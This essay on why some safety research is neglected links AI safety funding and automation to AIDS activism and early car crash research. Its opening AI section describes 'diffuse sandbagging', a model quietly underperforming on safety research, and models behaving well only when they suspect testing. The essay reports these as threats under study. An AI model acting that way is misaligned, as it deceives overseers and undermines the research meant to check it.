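Harder safety problems are not always more neglected. One way to learn whether a model detects signs that it is being tested is to examine its internals. This is the work of interpretability, the most crowded safety topic at the conferences. Researchers can publish useful studies there without coming near a full answer, so the question may remain unanswered despite a long list of papers, while a simpler job, such as writing harder tests, lacks funding.

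### How far the evidence separates the explanations

A shortage of trained people is the weakest explanation for the choice of topics. Most of the recent growth in safety papers came from outside the dedicated field, so other researchers can evidently take up the subject. The shortage may be real for biological risks, which only three papers address, but researchers in that area also have good reason not to publish their findings.

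Academics choose much of their work because progress on it can be measured quickly and conferences reward it. These two explanations can't really be separated with the evidence, because reviewers like numerical results. Commercial interest better explains why companies and universities study different harms. Research on some topics started late because advanced systems didn't exist yet, but that becomes a weaker excuse for delay as those systems arrive.

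None of this settles why companies give safety the share of compute that they do. If difficulty were the reason, safety teams would have run out of worthwhile experiments and would have little use for more chips. The available testimony suggests otherwise. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling very capable systems, wrote when he left in May 2024 that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". This is one person's account, given after a disagreement with the company's leaders, and it is now old. A list of the experiments that safety teams proposed and managers refused would be much better evidence, but no frontier lab seems to have published one.

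### Will automated research widen the gap?

AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, which could make the difference in measurement matter more. An AI agent can try hundreds of changes to a training method overnight if a score shows which ones worked. The agent is much less useful when a person has to interpret each result.

Suppose that running and scoring experiments takes 80% of the time in a capabilities project and 50% in a safety project, and that human judgement takes the rest. If AI makes the experimental part ten times faster, the capabilities project finishes about 3.6 times as fast as before, and the safety project about 1.8 times as fast. The gap in results grows even if budgets stay the same. These percentages are invented, and no one seems to have measured the real ones.

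The acceleration itself is better documented. METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). METR also thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research by July, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

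Some evidence suggests that judgement lags behind. When METR gave Mythos 5 an open-ended research task in June, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. Safety research needs this kind of judgement, but newer models may already be better at it.

Another obstacle to safety research is that an AI's help with it is harder to trust. A capabilities team can test an AI's suggestion by checking whether the score went up. A safety team that asks a model to help study misalignment has to consider that the model might itself be misaligned. One threat Anthropic assesses in its report is "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does slightly worse than it can on many research tasks. This would be hard to spot. Anthropic thinks it could probably prevent this from causing a catastrophe.

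Automation should still help with plenty of safety work. An agent can search for attacks that get past a model's defences, and a person can confirm each one by running it. Agents could also write some of the hard tests that evaluators lack, or read far more logs than a human team could. If labs gave these jobs enough compute, safety research might speed up a good deal.

Compute could then become the main constraint. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the recent doubling in speed came from more labour and did not hit a compute shortage, but that one may still slow progress later. If AI labour becomes plentiful and chips remain scarce, how compute is divided between safety and capabilities will matter more than how many people work in either field.

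Automation may also change the balance within safety research. AI agents will be most productive on attacks, defences and other problems with a clear score, which are already among the most crowded topics. The number of safety papers could rise very quickly while other questions remain open, such as whether a model behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested.

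## How did AIDS activists change medical research?

Between 1986 and 1992, people with AIDS and their supporters in the United States changed how researchers tested drugs and who could get those drugs before approval. They also had some influence on which research the government funded. Most had no scientific training. The fullest account is Epstein's *Impure Science* (1996), which draws on interviews with activists, researchers and officials. Epstein, a sociologist, openly sympathises with the activists but reports their mistakes and quarrels at length.

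AIDS is the late stage of infection with HIV, a virus that destroys the immune system's T cells. In the 1980s, patients usually died of opportunistic infections, which a healthy immune system controls.

### What was missing in the mid-1980s

When the US government announced the discovery of HIV in 1984, American doctors had only three licensed antiviral drugs, none of them fully effective. Nobody knew how to rid the body of the virus, so a cure was undoable science, and no protest could have produced one. Other research needed no breakthrough, but hardly anyone was doing it.

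Some of it concerned opportunistic infections. The deadliest was Pneumocystis pneumonia, which doctors already treated with a drug called pentamidine. Inhaling the drug as a mist might prevent the disease, and researchers could test this with a fairly simple trial. But the government's researchers concentrated on drugs against HIV itself. In 1986 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) began setting up fourteen centres to test such drugs, with $100 million and a plan to enrol 1,000 patients. By April 1987 they had enrolled 350.

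Activists blamed incompetence, while Anthony Fauci, who headed the NIH institute in charge, blamed the March 1987 approval of AZT, the first drug against HIV. Once doctors had a treatment for advanced AIDS, researchers could no longer ethically give patients at that stage a placebo (a dummy pill), so they had to redesign every trial that used one.

The trials also left out many people who were ill. Figures from 1989 show that black and Latino patients made up 42% of American adults with AIDS but 20% of the participants in government trials. For people who injected drugs, the figures were 28% and 11%. Until 1986, researchers routinely excluded women of childbearing age for fear of harming a fetus, and many still did so after the NIH changed its rules. Some people also didn't want to join. Many African Americans remembered the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left hundreds of black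 men with syphilis untreated to see how the disease developed.

Those who did enrol had reasons to break the rules. In the trial that led to AZT's approval, 145 patients took AZT and 137 took a placebo. When the trial ended early in September 1986, one patient on AZT had died, compared with 19 on the placebo. Patients understood that these deaths were the proof that the drug worked. Some in Miami opened their capsules and tasted the contents to find out whether they had AZT, which was bitter, or the placebo, which was sweet. Others pooled their pills so that everyone got some of the drug. Sharing makes the two groups more alike, so a trial needs more patients or more time to detect a difference.

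All this fits the definition of undone science quite well, except that it's hard to say who gained from the neglect. Activists complained that virologists dominated the committee that chose the trials and favoured the large drug studies they knew how to run. Inexperience seems to explain much of the rest of the neglect, since infectious disease specialists, unlike cancer researchers, had rarely organised big joint trials.

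### Testing a drug without the government

The trials of inhaled pentamidine are the clearest case of patients and their doctors filling a gap themselves. Researchers in the NIH programme rated the treatment a high priority in February 1987. They spent more than a year redrafting the trial plans and negotiating with the manufacturer, and didn't recruit a patient until June 1988.

In May 1987 a group of activists asked Fauci to recommend the treatment in the meantime. He refused because there were no data showing that it worked. One of them, Michael Callen, went home to New York and told his colleagues, "We're going to have to test it ourselves." They had just opened the Community Research Initiative, in which people with AIDS helped decide which trials to run and how. In San Francisco, a group of doctors called the County Community Consortium started its own trial. The NIH turned down its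 request for funding, so it got money from the manufacturer and the University of California. Patients received one of three doses, and nobody got a placebo.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a drug in the United States, inspected the New York group's methods and paperwork. In 1989 it approved inhaled pentamidine based on data from the two groups. According to Epstein, the agency had never before approved a drug solely on community research.

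This problem suited amateurs and family doctors unusually well because the drug already existed, the disease was easy to recognise, and the trial didn't need elaborate laboratory work. A 1989 test of Compound Q, an extract of Chinese cucumber, went less smoothly. Project Inform, a San Francisco group that advised patients on treatments, gave it to 42 people without a placebo group. Two of them fell into comas, and the FDA investigated but let the project continue. Martin Delaney, who led the group, said afterwards that finding answers took "a lot longer" than he had thought.

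Activists were not right about everything. Callen was right to press for pentamidine, but he also doubted that HIV caused AIDS.

### The protest at the FDA

By 1987 many activists saw the FDA as the main obstacle. A new drug usually had to pass three phases of trials. Researchers checked its safety in a small group, tested whether it worked, and then confirmed the result in more patients. The process often took six to eight years, longer than most people with AIDS expected to live.

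ACT UP, the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power, began in New York early that year, and chapters soon formed in other cities. On 11 October 1988 more than a thousand demonstrators surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Rockville, Maryland. Some lay on the ground holding cardboard tombstones, one of which read "I got the placebo. R.I.P." Police arrested two hundred people.

Before the protest, ACT UP's New York chapter wrote a 35-page handbook on the FDA's history and rules, and its media committee turned this into a few demands. The activists wanted patients to be able to get a drug once the first phase of trials had shown it to be safe. They also wanted researchers to stop using placebos, let participants take medicine against opportunistic infections, and open trials to everyone affected. When activists met FDA officials two weeks after the protest, they argued for only about five of the points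 on their list.

AIDS activists argued that the FDA's rules served a scientific ideal of standardised results and failed patients. In *Breaking the expertise barrier*, Parthasarathy (2010) treats such attacks on an agency's rules as one of four ways activists enter technical policy debates. The activists' argument also drew support on the right from the Heritage Foundation and the *Wall Street Journal*, which wanted less regulation of drug companies, while some liberal members of Congress worried about weakening consumer protection.

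The FDA had already begun to make concessions. In July 1988 it said it would let patients import small quantities of unapproved AIDS drugs for their own use. Activists were also starting to realize that faster approval would achieve little if there were few promising drugs to approve, so they turned to the NIH, where the dispute was about how to design trials.

### How outsiders became credible

Protest got activists into meetings, but it gave researchers no reason to trust their views on trial design. Activists needed lay expertise, which is technical competence that people without scientific credentials acquire and get scientists to recognise. *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) identifies four ways they achieved it. They learned the technical language, spoke for the patients whom trials needed, combined moral arguments with methodological ones, and took sides in disputes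 scientists were already having.

Mark Harrington, who became one of the leading activists in New York, had studied German culture at Harvard and was writing film scripts when he joined ACT UP. He stayed up one night listing the words he needed to understand, and the list grew into a fifty-page glossary for other members. Douglas Richman, a virologist, recalled that Harrington's first talk to researchers was so inaccurate that he would have punished a medical student for it, but he later considered Harrington an important contributor. Once activists could discuss a trial in technical terms, researchers felt bound by their professional norms to answer them, even when they looked as unconventional as Brenda Lein of San Francisco, who had a mohawk and seven earrings in one ear.

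Activists' technical knowledge wouldn't have been enough if they hadn't also represented patients. A trial needs people who will enrol and follow its rules, and researchers often couldn't find them. At one New York site, researchers screened 150 people with AIDS for trials of a new drug, ddI, and found three who were eligible. Activists could explain why patients stayed away or dropped out, and could help recruit participants. One group published a booklet to help people decide whether to join a trial.

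This made activists useful to researchers, but it didn't make them representative of everyone with AIDS. Michelle Roland, an activist who later trained as a doctor, said she had represented activists, who were only some of the people with AIDS. Donald Abrams, a gay researcher in San Francisco, asked what right activists had to speak for a community he also belonged to.

AIDS activists campaigned to open trials to more women, drug users and members of ethnic minorities. They argued that excluding these groups was unfair, because a trial was often the only way to get a promising drug. They also argued that it produced worse evidence, because doctors would later prescribe the drug to people unlike those in the trial. Researchers who preferred a uniform group of patients therefore had to defend that preference on both ethical and scientific grounds.

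The scientific argument was the weaker of the two, since nobody knew whether AIDS drugs worked differently in different groups. In 1991 a study in veterans' hospitals seemed to show that AZT affected white and minority patients differently. But the study had too few black and Latino patients to analyse each group separately, so the researchers combined them into a "minority" category with no obvious biological meaning.

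The dispute over the purpose of clinical trials predated AIDS activism. In 1983 Alvan Feinstein, a Yale authority on trials, contrasted two views. On the "fastidious" view, researchers should study similar patients under strict conditions to get a clean answer. On the "pragmatic" view, they should study the varied patients whom doctors actually treat, even if the answer is messier. Activists learned of the distinction in 1988 from *AIDS Treatment News*, a newsletter edited by John James, a former computer programmer.

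They had good reason to prefer the pragmatic view. Terry Sutton was going blind from a viral eye infection and wanted to join a trial of a drug that might save his sight. The rules excluded him because he had already tried another drug and so was no longer, in his words, a "pure subject".

Several government statisticians agreed with the activists. David Byar of the National Cancer Institute argued that patients could take other medicines during a trial as long as researchers assigned patients to the trial treatments at random. Random assignment spreads the other medicines fairly evenly across the groups, so they add noise to the results but don't systematically favour one treatment. Susan Ellenberg, the chief statistician for the NIH's AIDS trials, picked up an ACT UP paper at a conference in Montreal in June 1989. She disagreed with much of it but found many sensible points, and later invited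 activists into her working group.

In October 1990 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published two articles that adopted much of the activists' programme. One, by Byar and other statisticians, called for looser entry rules and a role for patients in planning trials. The other, by a leading AIDS researcher, argued that every group in a trial should get care as good as the best available outside it. Byar admitted that little in his article was new, since cancer researchers already did many of these things. The activists got AIDS researchers to do them too.

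### Access before approval

The standard objection to giving patients experimental drugs outside a trial was that nobody would then join the trial. Ellen Cooper, who headed the FDA's antiviral division, thought wide access could slow or even halt the research that future patients needed.

Delaney argued that restricting access to experimental drugs was ruining the research. People who joined a trial only to get the drug would lie about their history, take other medicines in secret, or leave if they suspected they were on the placebo. If patients could get the drug elsewhere, those who still volunteered would be more willing to follow the rules.

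Jim Eigo and other New York activists turned this argument into a proposal called the parallel track. Once the first phase of trials had shown a drug to be reasonably safe, the company would supply it free to people who couldn't or wouldn't join a trial, while the second phase went ahead. In June 1989 Fauci endorsed the idea, saying of patients that there was no need "to hold a gun to their heads" to get them into trials. He proposed starting with ddI, which works similarly to AZT and offered an alternative for people who couldn't tolerate AZT.

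Cooper's fear did not come true for ddI. Researchers completed the first of its second-phase trials even though patients could get the drug outside them, and in April 1992 the FDA's advisers concluded that it worked. This is encouraging, but it comes from one drug. The parallel track also depended on a company's willingness to give its product away, perhaps for years, so some activists soon wanted the FDA to approve drugs earlier and let companies sell them.

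### Seats on the committees

The NIH had meanwhile replaced its first set of centres with a larger network, the AIDS Clinical Trials Group, whose committees decided in private which trials to fund. In late 1989 members of ACT UP walked into one of its meetings uninvited. The NIH offered them an advisory group, but the activists wanted places on the committees. On 21 May 1990 a thousand people demonstrated at the NIH's headquarters, and police arrested 82.

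Later that year Fauci opened all the meetings, over the objections of many researchers. Each of the 22 community representatives received a regular committee seat, including on the executive committee. Fauci later said he had wanted a sense of how ordinary patients would react to the programme.

Committee seats gave activists some influence over priorities as well as methods. They wanted more research on opportunistic infections and fewer large trials of AZT and closely related drugs. By their count, dozens of compounds had blocked HIV in the laboratory, but hardly any had reached the first phase of testing in people. The committees could choose among trials, but they could do little about the shortage of good drugs to test.

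The activists therefore turned to basic science. The core of ACT UP's treatment committee in New York left to form the Treatment Action Group. In July 1992, at the international AIDS conference in Amsterdam, two of its members, Harrington and Gregg Gonsalves, presented a critical review of the NIH's entire AIDS programme, which cost about $1 billion a year. They argued that no one was coordinating work spread across so many institutes, and that researchers should study more closely how HIV destroys the immune system. They also called for a central office with real control over the budget. In 1993 Congress gave the NIH's Office of AIDS Research much of that power. Some scientists had wanted this too, so it's hard to say how much the review contributed.

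### What fast approval cost

A trial that waits for patients to die or fall seriously ill takes years. Activists, especially in San Francisco, wanted the FDA to accept a surrogate marker, a measurement that stands in for those outcomes. The obvious choice was the number of T cells in the blood, since people with fewer T cells were closer to serious illness.

Ellenberg pointed out that a good predictor isn't necessarily a good surrogate. A low T-cell count may mean that a patient will soon fall ill, but a drug that raises the count won't necessarily keep the patient alive. Doctors had recently learned this from certain drugs for irregular heartbeat, which improved the accepted marker but tripled the risk of dying from sudden cardiac arrest. The evidence on AZT was mixed. Patients whose T-cell counts rose did better than those whose counts didn't, but the drug helped more than the rise could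 explain.

In February 1991 the FDA's advisers unanimously accepted T-cell counts as evidence for drugs of AZT's type. That July they recommended ddI by five votes to two. The evidence for the next drug, ddC, was weaker. A study of AZT and ddC together had found large increases in T cells, but it had only 56 patients and no comparison group. Underground laboratories were already making ddC for as many as ten thousand people, by one estimate. In April 1992 the advisers voted eight to three to approve it for use with AZT, on the condition that further trials confirm the benefit, and the FDA followed their advice in June.

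In the main follow-up trial, reported in 1993, patients on the combination did no better overall than those on AZT alone. The drug stayed on the market anyway. The head of the FDA had promised to withdraw it if the evidence didn't hold up, but doing so would have been very hard because it was one of only three drugs against HIV.

The dispute over early treatment with AZT had larger consequences. In August 1989 the NIH stopped a trial of the drug in people who had HIV but no symptoms. After about a year, 33 of the 428 patients on placebo had developed AIDS, compared with 11 in a group of similar size on a low dose of AZT. The FDA then extended its approval to some 600,000 more Americans, although more than nine in ten of the placebo group had not developed AIDS.

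Researchers in Britain, Ireland and France were running a similar trial called Concorde. They decided the American results didn't settle the long-term question and carried on, although they let participants switch openly to AZT. The final results covered 1,749 people, half of whom had started AZT at once while the others waited until their health declined. After three years, 18% of each group had developed AIDS or died. Survival was 92% among those who started early and 94% among those who waited, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

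The results of the two trials can both be right. AZT may delay illness for a year or so and then stop working as the virus becomes resistant, which the American researchers had warned might happen. But Concorde also weakened the case for using T-cell counts to judge whether a drug works, because the people who started AZT early had higher counts throughout but did not live longer.

One American investigator said his colleagues would have been "strung up on trees" if they had withheld the early results. The pressure was reasonable, because no one wants to take a placebo when there is evidence that a drug works. But it also made it harder to learn how well the drug worked in the long term, and patients everywhere depended on the European researchers who continued their research.

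Epstein observed that by 1995 several of the most expert activists, particularly on the East Coast, had moved towards the fastidious view because they wanted hard data. In 1994 the Treatment Action Group opposed quick approval of saquinavir, one of a new class of drugs called protease inhibitors, and asked for a very large trial first. Other activists were furious, and the FDA approved the drug in December 1995.

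The sceptics had good reason for caution after ddC, but fast approval worked out better than they expected. In 1996 doctors began to combine protease inhibitors with older drugs, and deaths from AIDS fell sharply. Regulators had based the early approvals largely on T-cell counts and the amount of virus in the blood, and the amount of virus turned out to be a much better guide to how patients would fare. James had favoured measuring the virus years before. In 1991 nobody knew which marker was right, and the value of fast approval depended heavily on that choice.

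### The experts and everyone else

As some activists learned more of the science, they had less in common with the rest of the movement. Epstein borrows a distinction between "lay experts" and the "lay lay", the activists who hadn't learned the science. The lay experts were mostly well-educated white men, like many of the scientists they argued with. They wrote articles for other activists but became less accountable to the movement.

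Activists also disagreed about the movement's purpose. Many gay men with HIV wanted effective drugs as fast as possible. Others, including many women and people of colour, also wanted to confront unequal access to health care and discrimination in medicine. ACT UP's San Francisco chapter split over this in 1990, and the Chicago and Portland chapters soon split too. In New York, women who had staged a sit-in to get a meeting with NIH officials were angry to find the men of the treatment committee on their way to a social event with the same officials. Some of the women proposed a six-month halt to meetings with the officials, which the men could not understand after fighting so hard to be included.

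Once they had that place, the lay experts helped decide which topics counted as serious. Jason Heyman recalled that when he tried to raise alternative treatments at a meeting of the community representatives, a prominent activist told him to leave the room.

The activists outside this circle weren't always right either. Members of the New York women's caucus denounced a planned trial of AZT in pregnant women as unethical and bad science, partly because they thought it put the fetus before the woman. Several African-American women who were helping to run the trial objected strongly to the attack. The trial went ahead, and in 1994 its results showed that AZT cut the rate of mother-to-child HIV transmission by about two thirds.

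### What changed, and what it depended on

The movement's clearest effect was on trial design. AIDS researchers loosened their entry rules, allowed patients to take other medicines, and consulted them before starting trials. Access to drugs also changed a great deal. *AIDS and Objectivity*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, concludes that the conflicts over AZT "fundamentally transformed how the FDA operates". That seems fair for drugs against deadly diseases, but the activists don't deserve all the credit, because drug companies and a Republican administration also wanted faster approval.

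Activists had a smaller effect on research priorities, and it is harder to measure. They rescued pentamidine and helped to reorganise the NIH's AIDS programme, but they couldn't create new drugs. They also didn't end the use of randomised trials, which most of them came to value more as they learned about them. Drug companies kept control over their products, and AZT's launch price of at least $8,000 a year made it unaffordable in poor countries.

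The movement's leverage came mainly from its members, because researchers couldn't run trials without patients. By contrast, the people who sampled air beside refineries could embarrass a company, but the refinery ran whether or not they cooperated. Whether anyone has similar leverage over AI companies is a separate question.

This power depended partly on perception. When researchers tested the blood of placebo patients in the American trial of early AZT, they found very few who had secretly taken the drug, so cheating may have been rarer than the rumours suggested. Empty places in trials were harder to dismiss. Researchers had a selfish reason to agree to changes that could help patients, because the same changes could fill their trials.

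Other conditions helped. People with HIV often had years of fairly good health in which to campaign. Gay men and lesbians already had organisations, newspapers and political experience, and many had money and education. Of 413 New York ACT UP members surveyed, 80% were men, 78% were white, and 35% had done some postgraduate study. The scientists were divided, so activists had allies among them, and Fauci was willing to negotiate with people who had called him a murderer. Breast cancer campaigners, who organised nationally in the early 1990s, learned from the AIDS movement's methods.

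People with haemophilia had as much at stake, because contaminated blood products had infected thousands of them, but they organised much later. Only about one American in ten thousand has the condition, and most people with it had never met another. Jonathan Wadleigh, who helped to found their main activist group, began his activism at ACT UP meetings in Boston, where he was often the only person with haemophilia.

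## Why did crash protection go unstudied until cars were regulated?

Car crashes killed 49,000 Americans in 1965, according to the Levin Center's *Abraham Ribicoff and the Traffic Safety Hearings* (2022), but the injured and bereaved never organised as people with AIDS did twenty years later. Instead, a small number of doctors, engineers and politicians pushed car makers to work on crashworthiness, which means how well a vehicle protects the people in it during a crash. The companies mostly ignored crashworthiness in the cars they sold until Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in 1966. By then, however, researchers had learned a good deal about crash injuries, partly with the companies' money.

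### The second collision

When a car hits a wall, the people inside keep moving at the car's original speed until something stops them. For an unbelted driver in the 1950s, that was often the steering column, the windscreen or the road outside. William Haddon, a public health doctor, and his colleague James Goddard called this impact the "second collision" in 1962. *Safety Sells* (Albaum, 2005), a history of airbag regulation, suggests that they coined the term.

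Suppose a car travelling at 30 miles per hour stops over a distance of two feet as its front end crumples. A driver strapped firmly to the seat stops over about the same distance, decelerating at an average of 15 g (fifteen times the acceleration of gravity). An unbelted driver is still moving at 30 miles per hour when they hit the dashboard, which has almost stopped. If the dashboard gives way by one inch, whatever hits it decelerates at an average of about 360 g. If it gives way by six inches, the average is 60 g. Engineers can therefore make a crash survivable by holding people in place or by softening what they hit.

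Most people in road safety, including police officers, driving instructors and a network of associations led by the National Safety Council, believed that drivers caused almost all accidents and that cars were about as safe as manufacturers could make them. The manufacturers argued that since their cars didn't cause accidents, they only had to design them to be safe in normal use. The courts accepted this argument, according to *An Analysis of Industry Responses to Federal Regulations in Safety Requirements* (Bunch and Kubacki, 1978).

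Blaming drivers directed research towards drivers and confused the cause of a crash with the cause of an injury. Even if careless drivers caused every crash, a rigid steering column could still kill them. William Harper, a doctor who had advised insurers and police for fifteen years, complained in 1952, "We have spent too damn much time worrying about the cause of accidents." The president of General Motors (GM), John Gordon, still disagreed in 1961, when he told a safety conference that the idea of designing cars to make collisions harmless was a "perplexing combination of defeatism and wishful thinking".

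The Federal Highway Administration's *The Changing Federal Role* (2024) quotes that speech from *Unsafe at Any Speed*, the 1965 book by the lawyer Ralph Nader. Nader thought the car industry had deliberately kept attention on drivers. The President's Committee for Traffic Safety, for example, had government offices, but groups backed by car makers and insurers paid most of its staff's salaries. Nader was a campaigner, and many safety officials no doubt believed what they said, since driving does affect how many people die. *Redefining Risks and Redistributing Responsibilities* describes the dispute of the 1960s as one between "crash avoidance" and "crash-worthiness". Both approaches can save lives, but nearly all the effort went into crash avoidance.

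### Falls, rocket sleds and wrecked cars

Hugh DeHaven, the best-known crash researcher, suffered life-threatening injuries while training as a pilot in 1917. *Safety in accidents* recounts that he became convinced better engineering would have prevented the worst of them. He began his research with people who had fallen off buildings, and in 1942 he published a study of people who had survived falls of 50 to 150 feet. Ignoring air resistance, someone who falls that far lands at between 39 and 67 miles per hour, about the speed of a serious road crash.

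DeHaven concluded that the body could briefly withstand 200 g if the force acted across it rather than along its length. He examined only a handful of falls, all with remarkable outcomes, so the study couldn't establish how often people survive such forces. But it did show that hitting something at 50 miles per hour need not be fatal, and that the outcome depends a lot on what a person hits.

That year DeHaven founded a crash injury project at Cornell University's medical college. It studied plane crashes, and its first support came from the National Research Council, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Hugh DeHaven*. The work on cars began in 1949, when Elmer Paul, a police sergeant, had Indiana officers record in detail how people had died in crashes they might have survived. In 1951 the insurance company Liberty Mutual and the seat belt manufacturer Hickok asked Cornell to study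 car injuries. The larger project that followed in 1953 had military sponsors.

For that project, police and doctors in selected counties filled in long forms on the damage to cars and people. *Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979) calls it the first statistically valid collection of such data. The results, published in December 1954, contradicted the popular belief that it was safer to be thrown clear of a crash. Cornell estimated that about a fifth of victims had been hurt because they were thrown out, and that ejection more than doubled the risk of significant injury. Car makers soon began to fit stronger door latches.

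John Stapp, an Air Force doctor, studied the same problem in the laboratory. His team strapped animals and volunteers, including Stapp himself, to rocket-driven sleds and stopped them abruptly. When a good harness spread the force, people could withstand far more of it than doctors had assumed. The Air Force also found that car crashes sent more of its people to hospital than anything else, so it paid for crash tests at the University of California and the University of Minnesota.

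At the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), engineers crashed full-size cars with dummies inside to measure the forces on them. At Wayne State University in Detroit, researchers used cadavers to find out how hard a blow would fracture a skull. They used the results to draw a curve relating the strength of a blow to how long a person could withstand it, which later influenced the head injury limits in federal standards. The curve relied heavily on extrapolation, because the researchers had few cadavers and a cadaver can't show concussion.

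Most funders of this work had to deal with the injuries. The armed forces lost personnel and paid hospital bills, and Liberty Mutual paid claims. Hickok was an exception and hoped to sell seat belts. For car makers, the injuries were an externality, because they bore very little of the cost as long as the courts didn't hold them responsible.

Some money did come from the industry. Ford had started its own crash research in 1951 under Alex Haynes, an engineer with a background in aviation, and offered Cornell a large contribution. John Moore, who had succeeded DeHaven, refused to take money from only one car maker because it might make the results look biased. Chrysler then agreed to match Ford's grant. GM's vice-president for engineering told Moore that the company wasn't interested, and two more senior executives upheld the decision.

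Between 1955 and 1957, Ford and Chrysler gave $600,000 to the country's main study of car crash injuries, half of its budget of about $1.2 million for those three years. Ford spent about $21.8 million advertising its 1956 cars. GM eventually contributed to the study too, in 1957 according to Albaum and in 1958 according to Ronan, who says the money came indirectly through the industry's trade association.

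GM's safety engineer, Howard Gandelot, dismissed Cornell's finding about doors, telling a reporter, "No one knows exactly what happens in an accident." GM had turned down an opportunity to help find out. In 1955 Gandelot also chaired a trade association committee whose engineers concluded that seat belts were not essential for safe driving and might cause injuries. The committee was impressed by medical research in which experimenters strapped drugged dogs into a cage with window-washers' belts and dropped them. Ford and Chrysler refused to accept the committee's report, and the association never published it.

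Ford had meanwhile compared 81 crashed cars whose occupants had belts with 81 similar cars without them, and found about 60% fewer injuries with belts. The sample was small, but the comparison was a far better guide to what happens to people in cars.

### Did safety sell?

In September 1955 Ford launched its 1956 models with a safety campaign. Robert McNamara, who headed the Ford division, had argued for it partly by warning that the government would soon intervene if the industry didn't act. Every car had stronger door latches, a steering wheel with a recessed hub, and a mirror that was less likely to scatter glass. Buyers could pay extra for seat belts and a padded dashboard. Chevrolet, with a restyled car and more horsepower, took the lead in sales. By March 1956 Ford had replaced its advertisements with new ones about style and performance, and many in the industry concluded that "safety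 doesn't sell".

Ford's own figures show that people did buy the optional equipment. The table compares it with other options in their first year.

| Option | First year | Share of Ford buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety padding | 1956 | 45% |
| Automatic transmission | 1951 | 25% |
| Seat belts | 1956 | 14% |
| Tinted glass | 1952 | 6% |
| Power steering | 1953 | 4% |

Another count found that 11% of buyers got seat belts. Either way, demand surprised Ford. McNamara told a House subcommittee that the company suddenly needed 1,000 buckles a day from suppliers who were used to making about 50 a month. But almost nine out of ten buyers still went without belts, and nobody recorded how many of those who had them wore them.

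The sales figures don't show whether Ford's safety campaign sold any extra cars. Ronan gives two conflicting figures for the industry's decline in 1956, about 27% and about 15%, so new-car registrations seem safer to use. They show Ford's market share rising from 27.6% to 28.4% while GM's stayed at 50.8%. In 1957, with a new design and no safety campaign, Ford's share rose again to 30.4%. The campaign clearly didn't ruin the company. Some Ford officials believed it had sold 200,000 extra cars, though Ronan doesn't explain how they arrived at that number.

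Nader claimed that GM executives pressed Ford to end the campaign because talk of accidents put people off driving. His claim fits what GM's engineers were saying in public, but Ronan's evidence for it comes from Nader and other critics of GM.

The slogan affected research whether or not it was true. GM and Ford both worked on an early form of airbag in about 1958 and then dropped it. According to Nader, they later refused even to discuss it with outside scientists. In 1966, the Senate Commerce Committee said it could not judge whether safety sold, but that the industry's belief that it didn't had "plainly resulted in the inadequate allocation of resources to safety engineering".

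### General Motors and the Senate

Kenneth Roberts, a congressman from Alabama, began a series of hearings on car safety in 1956. They attracted little notice but led to a 1964 law that required safety equipment on cars bought by the federal government. The government's purchasing agency published a list of 17 items in June 1965, including a steering column that absorbed the force of an impact. The government was a large customer, so car makers had a reason to develop such equipment before they were required to fit it to cars sold to the public.

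Abraham Ribicoff, a senator from Connecticut, opened a broader investigation in March 1965. He had read a review of a collection of research papers edited by Haddon and two colleagues, and Albaum lists this among the causes of the hearings. So existing research helped bring about the political attention that later led to funding for more studies.

In July the subcommittee questioned GM's leaders in front of television cameras. Robert Kennedy asked how much the company had spent on safety research in 1964 and how much profit it had made. They first answered that it had spent $1.2 million and made $1.7 billion. GM later insisted that the research figure should have been $193 million.

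According to the first answer, GM had spent seven cents on safety research for every $100 of profit, and according to the second, more than $11. Albaum doesn't break down either figure, but the second is about 160 times the first, so they probably measured different things. The smaller one may have covered only research on crashes and injuries. The larger one probably included ordinary engineering on brakes, tyres and lights, which GM would have done anyway because buyers expect a car to stop reliably. Without a list of projects, neither figure shows how much GM spent on crashworthiness, and figures for AI safety spending have the same weakness.

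Kennedy had better evidence that GM's leaders paid little attention to the subject. Time reported that none of the executives at the hearing had seen a Cornell survey that compared GM's door hinges unfavourably with other companies' designs. By then GM had been helping to fund Cornell's work for seven or eight years.

In testimony quoted by the Cry Wolf Project, a campaign site, GM's chairman, Frederic Donner, said safety devices should stay optional "until a very high proportion of the customers select the item", unless there was a compelling reason to make them standard. This policy made progress depend on customers who knew very little about crash injuries. Car makers had made front lap belts standard by January 1964, but only after New York State passed a law about them.

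Nader, who had advised Ribicoff's staff, published *Unsafe at Any Speed* that November. Its famous opening chapter is about the Chevrolet Corvair's tendency to go out of control, a crash-avoidance problem. A later chapter explains the second collision and summarises research by DeHaven, Stapp and Cornell that was up to twenty-three years old. It then emerged that GM had hired private detectives to investigate Nader, including his politics and personal life. GM's president, James Roche, apologised to him before the subcommittee in March 1966. The scandal badly weakened the industry's resistance to new laws.

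### How the Act created work for researchers

The Senate passed the Act 76 to 0 and the House 365 to 0, and President Johnson signed it on 9 September 1966. It required the federal government to issue safety standards for new vehicles, do research and testing, and publish the results. Haddon became the first head of the agency that enforced it, now called the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

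The standards had to specify how a car performed rather than how the manufacturer built it. Under the steering column standard, a block shaped like a human torso hits the steering wheel at 15 miles per hour, and the force on its chest must not exceed 2,500 pounds. Somebody had to find out what speed was realistic, how much force a chest can take, and how to design a block that behaved like a person and gave the same result each time.

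A standard like this creates demand for research on both sides. The agency needs evidence to justify it, and companies need tests to show that they comply and data if they want to object. In 1970 the agency proposed a faster test for steering columns and a lower limit on the force. The manufacturers replied that no data supported the change and that some of what the agency wanted couldn't be measured accurately. The agency eventually dropped the proposal. Before 1966 a lack of data had only helped companies that wanted to do nothing, but now it could also stop the agency from changing a standard, so the agency had a strong reason to collect data.

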